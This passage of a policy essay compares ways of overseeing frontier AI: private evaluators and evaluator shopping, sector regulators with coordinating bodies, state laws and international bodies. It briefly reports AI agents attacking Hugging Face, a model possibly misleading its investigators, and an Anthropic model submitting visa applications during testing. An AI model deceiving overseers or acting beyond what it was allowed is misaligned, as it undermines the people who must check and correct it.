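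Anthropic's proposed framework, which is not law, goes further on independence. It would require evaluators to disclose their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment, and might bar their staff from taking jobs with developers for a period afterwards. Anthropic suggests paying evaluators from public money or a common industry fund. Evaluators would have to keep trade secrets, but a developer generally couldn't stop them from publishing criticism, including of its conduct during the review. Anthropic would also like the government to develop the ability to do this work itself, and perhaps eventually to replace private evaluators.

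| | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law from January 2027 | House bill, in committee in September 2026 | Company proposal |
| Duty to hire an evaluator | None | Very large developers | All covered developers |
| Who chooses | Developer | Developer | Developer, with random assignment as an option |
| Who pays | Developer may pay | Not fixed in the licensing rules | Government or pooled funding suggested |
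| Who receives the findings | No duty to tell the state | Commerce Department and developer | Public |
| Penalty for poor work | Suspension or loss of status | Loss of licence | Low rating; loss of licence if a government adopts licensing |

### Shopping for a lenient evaluator

A hypothetical example illustrates the conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator expects to earn $10 million from a developer over the next few years, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that contract by 40 percentage points. The harsh report then costs the evaluator $4 million on average. A lenient report risks its licence, which is worth $30 million in future business, but if the regulator catches only one lenient report in 20, the average loss is $1.5 million, so the lenient report pays better. To reverse this, the regulator would have to either catch more than about 13% of lenient reports or stop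 the developer from deciding who gets the contract.

California bans payments that depend on an evaluation's result, so a developer can't offer a bonus for a good report. But the developer can still respond to a bad report by hiring a different evaluator the next year.

Even if five evaluators use different methods in good faith, one of them will be the least demanding, and developers can hire that one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping". To prevent it, Anthropic proposes that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, then assign them to developers at random from among the highly rated ones. Random assignment takes away the developer's choice, but ratings alone might not help much, because a developer could seek out a low-rated evaluator in the hope of an easier evaluation.

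Evaluators can also depend on a developer even if they don't charge it a fee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR needed them to read more than 70,000 messages from about 1,200 agents. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI may have behaved well throughout, but an evaluator that needs this kind of help will find it awkward to get into a dispute with the company that provides it.

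### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, worked under a similar arrangement before the financial crisis. From 1975, American regulators officially recognised certain agencies and wrote their ratings into financial rules, so recognition worked much like a licence. Around the same time, the agencies stopped relying on fees from investors and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. A bank that had packaged mortgages into a security could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the ratings it wanted to use.

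*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. The fees were one cause, but the agencies also underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, a mistake that an agency with no conflict of interest could have made.

Many investors needed credit ratings to satisfy regulations, whether or not they trusted them. This weakened the argument, made by defenders of the system, that rating agencies would stay honest to protect their reputations because investors wouldn't value ratings they didn't trust. A law that requires AI developers to get evaluations would create the same kind of guaranteed demand.

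More competition among rating agencies doesn't seem to have helped. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency. As Fitch gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave companies higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. The economist Lawrence White, in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), pointed instead to how few clients the agencies had for mortgage securities. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, so no single one matters much to an agency. But a small number of banks issued most of the mortgage securities, and each could threaten to take a lot of business elsewhere. Frontier AI looks more like the mortgage market because it has only a few, rich developers.

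The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign rating agencies to these securities. In the final law, Congress told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never put it into practice. American finance therefore provides little evidence about whether assignment works.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, in western India, which since 1996 has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the regulator to see what would happen if the plants did neither.

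The sample was 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 of them got a new system, while the other 240 continued as before. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit and repeated some measurements.
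- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just under the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and they were more truthful about the plants in the new one. This suggests that the difference came from the incentives rather than the auditors' character.

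The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, or about a fifth of the typical variation in emissions between plants. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant or cut off its electricity, and it mainly used these penalties against extreme offenders. Honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

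The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might do little without the repeat measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part couldn't count on getting the full effect.

### What would carry over to AI?

Pooled payment would carry over most easily. Developers could pay a compulsory levy that a public agency uses to pay evaluators at a fixed rate. The sums would be small for companies of this size. The levy would also have to cover the cost of running the models, or evaluators would still depend on free credits from developers.

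Random assignment would work less well here than it did in Gujarat, because the market is so small. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a real pool of qualified auditors doesn't exist yet. An agency can't randomise much between three qualified evaluators, and any of them might expect to meet the same developer again within a year. Their staff might also hope to work for that developer. Assignment would still remove the developer's direct threat to hire another evaluator, which is the main flaw in the present proposals.

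The small market also makes bad evaluators harder to catch. The researchers in Gujarat could compare hundreds of reports and notice that too many fell just below the pollution limit. Five developers with two reports each would produce only ten a year, so a regulator could take a long time to see a pattern.

Repeat checks are the hardest part to copy. An engineer who measures the same chimney a few days later should get a similar number, and a large difference suggests somebody cheated or was careless. But two good teams attacking the same AI safeguards may get different results because one had a better idea. If evaluators are paid for agreeing with the second team, an evaluator could be penalized for finding something that team missed.

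A second team could still confirm that the evaluator ran the tests it described and that the records support its conclusions. It could also try a few well-known attacks, since an evaluator that missed those probably made little effort. The regulator could ask a developer to put a known weakness into a test copy of a model, then see whether the evaluator finds it. This would give officials a check nearly as direct as a pollution reading, but only for kinds of weakness they already understand.

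### The test case

Under SB 813, the developer might not have hired an evaluator. If it has, the evaluator tells the developer on day 12 that the model can break into well-defended networks, and may tell nobody else. The annual report that an IVO sends to California covers the IVO's methods, funding and governance, but not its findings about particular models. The developer can release the model on day 30. If hackers later use the model to attack a hospital, the audit could become evidence in court.

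The FRONTIER Act's July text would bring in the government sooner if the developer were large enough to need an IVO. An IVO that decides a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, in this case by day 15. The Secretary could then suspend the release with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. An order issued on day 15 could last until day 60, which is enough time for a serious attack on the safeguards.

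The difficulty is judging whether the risk is "imminent", which the bill defines as present or impending. The developer would argue that an unreleased model behind working safeguards poses neither kind of risk. The evaluator has to decide within days, and the developer is a client that may be paying it and can replace it. The evaluator could instead report the weakness to the Commerce Department without calling the risk imminent. This would protect its licence and let officials know about the problem before day 30, but it wouldn't trigger the referral.

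A system closer to Gujarat's would make the evaluator's judgment easier to trust. The evaluator would have no contract to lose, and a second team could spend some of the remaining 18 days attacking the same safeguards. If either team broke through, the developer would find it hard to insist that the safeguards were sufficient. If both failed, that would be mildly reassuring, though 18 days isn't long.

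In Clark and Hadfield's original design, the private regulator might be able to forbid the release, since it directly regulates its clients. The developer's obvious response would be to switch regulators on day 13. A government that adopted this design would need a rule against changing regulators while a serious finding is unresolved.

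## Existing regulators joined by a coordinating body

Another option is to leave most AI regulation to the agencies that already regulate hospitals, banks and telephone networks, and to add a coordinating body that keeps their decisions consistent. The British government has generally taken this approach since 2023. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of President Trump's AI task force, suggested that the group might end up dividing AI regulation among US federal agencies (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026).

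### The case against a new agency

The main argument for relying on existing regulators is that the harm an AI system can do depends on what people use it for. The UK government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave the example of a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop. A chatbot that helps to diagnose patients needs much stricter rules, even if it uses the same technology. The government therefore asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields, but didn't at first make this a legal duty.

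Those regulators also know their fields. By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. American bank supervisors published guidance in 2011 on how banks should test the mathematical models they rely on. A new AI agency would have to hire its own doctors and bankers or keep asking the existing agencies for advice. A hospital might also get conflicting instructions from two regulators. In its national legislative framework of March 2026, the White House advised Congress to work through existing regulators rather than create a new federal rulemaking body for AI.

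In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. These recommendations leave open which agencies should do the work, but if AI's effects depend largely on how hospitals and banks adopt it, it seems sensible to involve the officials who already inspect them.

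The case for regulating AI by its use is weaker for the dangers that worry people most about frontier models. A model that can break into computer networks threatens hospitals, banks and power stations, and the attacker is not a regulated business in any of those sectors. Sector regulators also first see AI as a finished product, often months after a developer trained the underlying model. And a dozen agencies would each need their own staff who understand frontier models, whereas a single agency could use one team for every sector.

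### How agencies share a field

Governments have long divided subjects between agencies. Fifteen American federal agencies have a role in food safety, according to the legal review site Jotwell. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip* cites research showing that the average federal law gives tasks to almost three executive agencies. The legal scholar Biber (2012) thinks there will always be questions about how far to combine or separate such decisions.

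Merging the agencies doesn't remove the need to coordinate. Freeman and Rossi (2012) note in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that Congress gave a new director of national intelligence broad authority over the budgets and staff of American intelligence agencies, but the director still had to coordinate with the Defense Department's intelligence units. An AI agency would similarly have to work with the FDA whenever a model was used in a medical device.

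Freeman and Rossi sort the tools of coordination into four groups: consultation, written agreements, joint policymaking and direction by the president. Consultation can be anything from a courtesy to a veto:

| Type of consultation | What the deciding agency must do | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Optional | Nothing, but it may ask others | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may consult other agencies before registering a pesticide |
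| Compulsory | Ask before acting | Agencies consult wildlife officials on projects that could harm protected species |
| Public response | Publish the advice and answer it | The EPA answers the Agriculture Department's comments on pesticide rules |
| Default | Follow the advice unless it conflicts with the agency's legal duties, and publish findings to justify any refusal | The federal energy regulator licenses hydropower dams |
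| Concurrence | Get the other agency's agreement | The Interior Department needs the EPA's consent to rules on coal-mining waste |

A legally advisory power can work like a veto. Wildlife officials, for example, only advise other agencies on protected species, but an agency that ignores them risks penalties and defeat in court. With actual vetoes, two agencies that each need the other's consent can block a decision indefinitely.

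Written agreements are probably the most common tool. Agencies use them to divide up work, share information or coordinate approvals. In 1954, for example, the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) agreed that only one of them would normally take action against a company over a prescription drug advertisement. These agreements are quick to write and often under ten pages long, but courts generally won't enforce them. Freeman and Rossi also found no single database of them, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what agencies have promised each other.

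In joint policymaking, agencies write a rule together. The EPA and the road-safety agency did this for cars in 2010, because greenhouse gas limits and fuel economy targets affect the same engines. Carmakers could then design for one set of requirements. Joint rules take more work than agreements between agencies, but they bind companies.

The president can also direct agencies through White House offices, councils and task forces. This can settle disputes the agencies can't settle themselves, though the result may depend on who is president.

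Much coordination is informal. Freeman and Rossi describe a group of career officials from several departments who met regularly over lunch for 25 years to compare problems. Most policymaking between American agencies is also voluntary, according to *When we walk in the White House*. Officials who already trust each other may consult each other without a law requiring it. But such habits can disappear when people change jobs, and the public can't easily see them. On balance, Freeman and Rossi expect the benefits of coordination to be substantial in many cases, partly because agencies that overlap can check one another's work. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the government on procedure, used their study as the basis for a formal recommendation on joint rules, agreements and consultation.

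### Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is an example of a coordinating body with almost no authority of its own. It brings together four regulators:

- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) deals with monopolies and consumer protection.
- The Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law.
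- Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety.

In its annual report for 2024/25, the DRCF called itself a voluntary forum. It can't give orders to its members or to companies. Its members have much more power. The CMA and Ofcom can each fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for some offences, and the ICO can fine up to 4%.

These regulators' aims can conflict. Google planned to block third-party cookies, which advertisers use to track people, in its Chrome browser. This would have improved privacy, but it might have deprived rival advertising firms of data while Google kept its own. The CMA and the ICO worked on the case together, and in 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google. Cooperation helped the two regulators reach a consistent position, but it was the CMA's powers that made the commitments binding.

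The government has given the DRCF small sums for particular projects. It provided £2 million for a pilot advice service, and the DRCF's *News & Events* page announced another £800,000 in September 2025 for an online library of digital regulation. The members also contribute their own staff and research.

Most of the DRCF's results are publications, events and advice. Its *Annual Reports* list papers on AI assurance, synthetic media and AI agents, as well as a forum on responsible generative AI. SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026) summarises the lessons that the DRCF published in July 2026 from its members' own use of generative AI. For 2026/27, the DRCF (2026) plans research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the measures regulators use to manage those risks, and a shared research programme. This work is useful, but it's hard to tell whether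 it has prevented any harm, and a company can't be sure that a joint paper will protect it from enforcement.

In 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended putting the DRCF on a statutory footing so that it could settle conflicts between its members, but the government left the forum voluntary. A forum with that power could give companies clearer answers, but it could also weaken the independence that Parliament gave each regulator, because three of them might outvote the fourth on its own subject.

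The DRCF's membership limits its usefulness for AI more than its lack of power does. Its members do not include a health regulator, AISI or the National Cyber Security Centre. They regulate digital markets, which is a different job from overseeing frontier models.

### Sharing advice and incident reports

A coordinator can also run services that no regulator would provide alone. In 2024 the DRCF began a one-year pilot of a joint advice service, the AI and Digital Hub. A company with a new product that raised questions for at least two of the four regulators could send one query and get one informal answer for free. The forum then published case studies so that other companies could use the answers. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF AI Digital Hub pilot report* (2025), the DRCF concluded that such a service could be of significant value to innovators and regulators. The DRCF was assessing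 its own pilot, but such a service is cheap to run and its benefit to a small company is easy to see.

Incident databases could matter more for safety. The public AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, has catalogued well over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. It relies heavily on news reports, so it will miss a mistake that a hospital keeps quiet. Aviation has a better source in the confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, through which pilots and others report safety problems. The FAA usually waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional breach. Pilots are more comfortable reporting to NASA than to the FAA because NASA can't punish them. An AI database might need a similar separation between the office that collects reports and the office that fines companies.

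The American government has begun to build narrower platforms for AI. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, created a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure work together to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse should reduce duplicated work, since ten organisations using the same AI model might otherwise each find and report the same flaw. It only handles software vulnerabilities, so it doesn't help with other problems, such as a model that gives bad medical advice.

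### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a more political coordinator, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks as members.

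The White House AI task force's formal mandate is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI and to protect and improve the lives of Americans. It has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and to determine what the federal government should be responsible for. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. An early press account, Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), also lists preventing overregulation as an aim.

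The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which puts the deadline in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at that meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton will help lead a working group on the White House accord with AI companies, and Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems.

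The task force acted before it adopted a charter. After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, the task force's leaders responded by telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). They warned that they would not tolerate delays in reporting. But the task force cannot impose penalties itself, so the warning depended on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the president.

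That wish can produce results quickly. In early December the six signatories of the accord agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January. The commitments remain voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

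Curi reports that Kupor and other officials expect securities law to partly make up for this. A company that misleads investors about its audits could face legal trouble, just as it could for misleading them about its profits. This gives companies a real incentive to describe their audits honestly, and it uses an existing regulator. But securities law protects investors, and a model can endanger other people without lowering the company's share price.

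The DRCF brings together regulators with strong legal powers, but it has nobody who can settle a dispute between them. The Super Intelligence Force has direct access to a president who can settle such disputes quickly, but none of its four leaders runs a health or banking regulator. The task force is also temporary, so if it recommends dividing AI oversight among agencies, someone will have to keep coordinating them after it reports.

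### A hospital assistant gives dangerous advice

A hypothetical case shows where divided regulation could fail. An American hospital buys an AI assistant that answers doctors' questions about drug doses. A small software company built it on a large developer's frontier model. The assistant recommends ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys. A doctor follows the advice and the patient dies. The fault could lie in the hospital's records, the software company's instructions to the model, or the developer's recent update to the model.

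The hospital is the easiest to investigate. The state health department licenses it and can inspect its records, as can the federal agency that runs Medicare, the insurance programme for older people. If the assistant counts as a medical device, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days.

If the assistant is a device, the FDA can inspect the software company, look at its complaint files and test records, and take the product off the market. But in 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a device, as long as the professional can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. The company will argue that its assistant shows its sources and so isn't a device. If the company is right, the hospital has no duty to tell the FDA about the death, and the FDA has no right to the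 company's files under its device rules.

The model developer is harder for the FDA to regulate. The agency's authority depends on a product's intended use, and the developer sells a general model that can write poems as well as calculate doses. The FDA's quality rules for devices also exempt companies that only make components. The agency can ask the software company what it knows about the model, but if that company is a small customer, it may have no contractual right to the developer's test results or update records.

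The FTC can demand documents from the developer if it suspects unfair or deceptive practices. But it specialises in consumer protection and competition, and a developer that warned customers not to rely on its model for medical decisions may not have deceived anyone. CAISI, the American testing institute, can only ask for documents. The family could obtain records through a lawsuit, but that may take years, and a settlement could keep them secret. So no health regulator has a clear right to find out quickly whether the weekend's update caused the death.

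Nobody has a clear duty to look for the same fault elsewhere. If the update made the model misread decimal points, an insurer's claims software that uses the same model could be making similar errors. A state insurance commissioner would see those errors, and the health department would see the death. The agencies might learn from a shared database that both problems began on the same weekend, but only if both reported to it and named the underlying model.

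Britain would have a similar problem. Its medicines regulator could investigate the product and its hospital inspectorate could investigate the hospital, but they would have to coordinate outside the DRCF. In the European Union, national authorities would examine the product and the AI Office could demand documents from the model developer, so some authority would have access to each part.

Banking law offers a way to fill the gap without a new agency. Under a 1962 law, American bank supervisors can examine companies that provide certain services to banks, much as if the bank had done the work itself. The credit union regulator lacks this power and has repeatedly asked Congress for it. In 2023 the UK Parliament let financial regulators oversee outside suppliers that the Treasury designates because their failure could threaten the financial system. Legislators could give health regulators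 a similar power to trace a fault from the hospital to the model developer. But if every sector regulator had this power, a developer might receive 20 overlapping demands about the same update. A coordinating body could combine the regulators' questions into one request.

### State offices and federal preemption

American states have also given existing agencies responsibility for overseeing frontier AI. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

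New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will report incidents within 72 hours to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A financial regulator has experience examining large companies, while an emergency office is better at responding at any hour. Neither had much reason to employ experts on frontier models before these laws.

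Trump has tried to stop states from setting their own AI rules. His executive order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so blocking one outright requires an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit. Congress had been reluctant to intervene, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

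Supporters of a uniform rule argue that a developer makes one model for the whole country and can't sensibly build a different one for each state. They say complying with fifty sets of definitions and deadlines would cost money without making anyone much safer. They also argue that a large state could set national policy for people who can't vote there, and that state officials lack the classified information federal agencies have about foreign threats.

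The existing laws still conflict only modestly in practice. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet both states' deadlines, apart from California's rule for imminent danger. New York also amended its law to bring it closer to California's. California lets its emergency office accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own, if the federal one is at least as strict, so that a developer needn't report twice. The case for uniformity would be much stronger if one state required something that another prohibited.

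The alternative is a federal minimum that states can exceed, as they can with the minimum wage. States can then react to a new danger while Congress is still debating it, and a state attorney general can act when federal officials choose not to. The mortgage market before 2008 illustrates the risk of removing this protection. In 2004 a federal banking regulator exempted national banks from state laws against predatory lending without imposing equally strict rules of its own. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) found that national banks in states with such laws then made more loans with penalties for early repayment than national banks elsewhere.

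Preemption is still an option, but that experience suggests that Congress should write the federal rule first and displace only the state laws that cover the same ground. For example, a federal body could handle the testing of frontier models while states continued to regulate how hospitals, employers and landlords use them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act outline take opposite sides on how much to leave to the states.

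### The test case

Sector regulators don't test frontier models for hacking ability, so the developer in the test case would have submitted its model to a testing institute. On day 12 the institute tells the developer what it found, and the coordinating body passes the finding to the regulators whose industries are at risk. In Britain, financial regulators could press banks to fix weak systems, and Ofcom could do the same with telecoms companies. In the United States, Clayton could alert the relevant agencies within hours. The design's main advantage is that it gives the likely victims 18 days to prepare, and warning them comes more naturally under this design than under any other.

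The coordinator would have more trouble with the developer's claim that its safeguards are sufficient. A bank supervisor can judge whether a bank is ready for an attack, but not whether a model's filters will stop an attacker. The regulators would have to rely on the institute's opinion.

They also couldn't order a delay under their ordinary powers, because the developer isn't a bank, a hospital or a telecoms company. The FTC could act if the developer advertised safeguards it knew were weak. California's Attorney General could sue if the release broke the developer's own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. The finding wouldn't count as a critical safety incident under that law, since it came from a test and nobody had been hurt. Federal officials might turn to export controls again, with all the drawbacks of the June order.

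A legislature could improve this by giving one agency the power to delay a release and choosing the right kind of consultation. If five agencies had to agree, they could easily use up the 18 days. Under a default rule like the one for hydropower, the lead agency would have to follow the testers' advice or publish its reasons for rejecting it, which it could do in a week.

Without such a law, the developer can release the model on day 30. The bank supervisor could then tell banks not to use it, but a criminal could still use it against them.

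## International bodies

A bank supervisor can warn the banks in its own country about a dangerous model, but it has no authority over a developer or an attacker abroad. The simplest argument for international action is that a model released in one country can harm people in all the others, most of whom have no vote on the laws that apply to its developer. The signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch government, accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

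Governments also worry about falling behind one another. Suppose two countries have frontier developers, and both would be safer if every model went through 60 days of testing. If only one country requires this, its developers lose customers, and it may lose a military advantage too. Each government may therefore decline to require testing, although each would prefer that both require it. An agreement solves the problem only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping to it.

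A country has its own reasons to test models, since its hospitals and banks are among the likely victims. An international agreement also wouldn't need many members to cover most of the industry. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A deal between those two governments would therefore cover about 90% of that capacity.

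### Four tasks and their precedents

Three papers from 2023 set out most of the designs that people still discuss. Maas and Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed the proposals that existed by then and sorted them into seven models, including bodies for emergency response and for sharing the benefits of AI. Four tasks come up most often, each with a favourite precedent:

| Task | Usual precedent | What the precedent does |
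|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Summarises research for governments |
| Common standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets minimum rules that governments apply to their own airlines |
| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons |
| Joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Runs equipment that its members share |

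*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) proposes four bodies that only partly match this list. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, if it could keep politics out of its work. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and might also monitor compliance. An AI Safety Project would do joint research. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire AI systems and distribute them to societies that would otherwise go without. It would not test or block models, but it could give poorer countries a reason to join the rest of the system.

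The CERN comparison is the weakest of the four as a model for oversight. European governments founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could easily afford large particle accelerators alone. Safety researchers, by contrast, mostly lack access to frontier models that private companies own. Ho and colleagues recognise that their AI Safety Project would have to overcome this obstacle. Even if it did, better research would help only once someone required developers to use it.

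*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. A country would pass if its regulator enforced international minimum standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them specialised chips.

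Aviation already works partly like this. ICAO can't ground an airline, but it audits how well each government supervises its own aviation industry, and other countries can act when that supervision falls short. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator downgraded Mexico's safety oversight after its own assessment, and Mexican airlines couldn't add new flights to the United States until September 2023. This gave Mexico a strong reason to fix the problem without international inspectors having to check its airlines directly. But the system relies on detailed standards that countries agreed over decades, and on a market that airlines can't do without.

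### The network of testing institutes

National testing institutes have had an international network since November 2024, originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to a new focus on the science of evaluation. The UK became the network's coordinator.

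The network's members run joint tests and write guidance, but the network can't compel them or companies to do anything. Singapore, Japan and the UK led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Sharing this work makes sense because few institutes have staff who can judge answers in a dozen languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every member except the United States among the participants.

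In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It advises independent evaluators on how to make their results comparable. Evaluators should always mark answers using the same criteria and graders. They may need to vary the prompts, however, because they learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that works badly on it. The choice depends on whether they want to compare models under identical conditions or find out the most that each can achieve.

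The guidance covers only existing automated tests and leaves out red teaming, human uplift studies, agent tests and the interpretation of results. The test that matters most in the test case, breaking into a company network, is an agent test, so the members haven't yet agreed on how to run it. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next round will pay particular attention to agents.

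The members also disagree about what the network is for. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would use it to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. Pairs of countries may cooperate more closely than all ten members can. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks, and the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

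### The UN panel and the climate precedent

The United Nations is working to build scientific consensus on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every region, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings. The panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026.

The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Its central finding is that good rules depend on solid evidence, but governments that wait for it may miss their chance to prevent harm. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, added that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The chairs made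 no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

The history of the climate panel, the IPCC, is a fair guide to what an international panel on AI can achieve. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988. Scientists review published research for the panel, which does none of its own, and governments then approve the summary line by line. This is slow, but governments find it difficult to dismiss a summary they have approved. The first IPCC report came out in 1990 and helped governments to agree a climate convention two years later. Global emissions have risen a great deal since then, so agreement about the science didn't settle who should bear the cost of acting on it.

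There are two reasons to expect less from the AI panel. Climate scientists can measure temperatures themselves, while much of the evidence about frontier models belongs to the developers, and the panel has no right to see it. AI also changes faster than the climate. The panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, which would make it three to eight times as long in the year between two reports.

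The panel also has to persuade governments that it is neutral. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a "fragile equilibrium" in which scientists need freedom from political pressure, but governments ignore advice that takes no account of politics. A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that it did not establish the panel's independence.

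The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was the first forum on AI in which all 193 UN member states could take part. Before the meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments seem to worry more about missing out on AI than about a model that breaks into networks, and any global body will have to offer them something that addresses that worry.

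Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion among policy experts two weeks later. Some saw the Geneva talks as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance, while others thought the talks had stayed abstract. The dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, although the panel's mandate lasts three years. One expert thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new rules.

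### China's alternative

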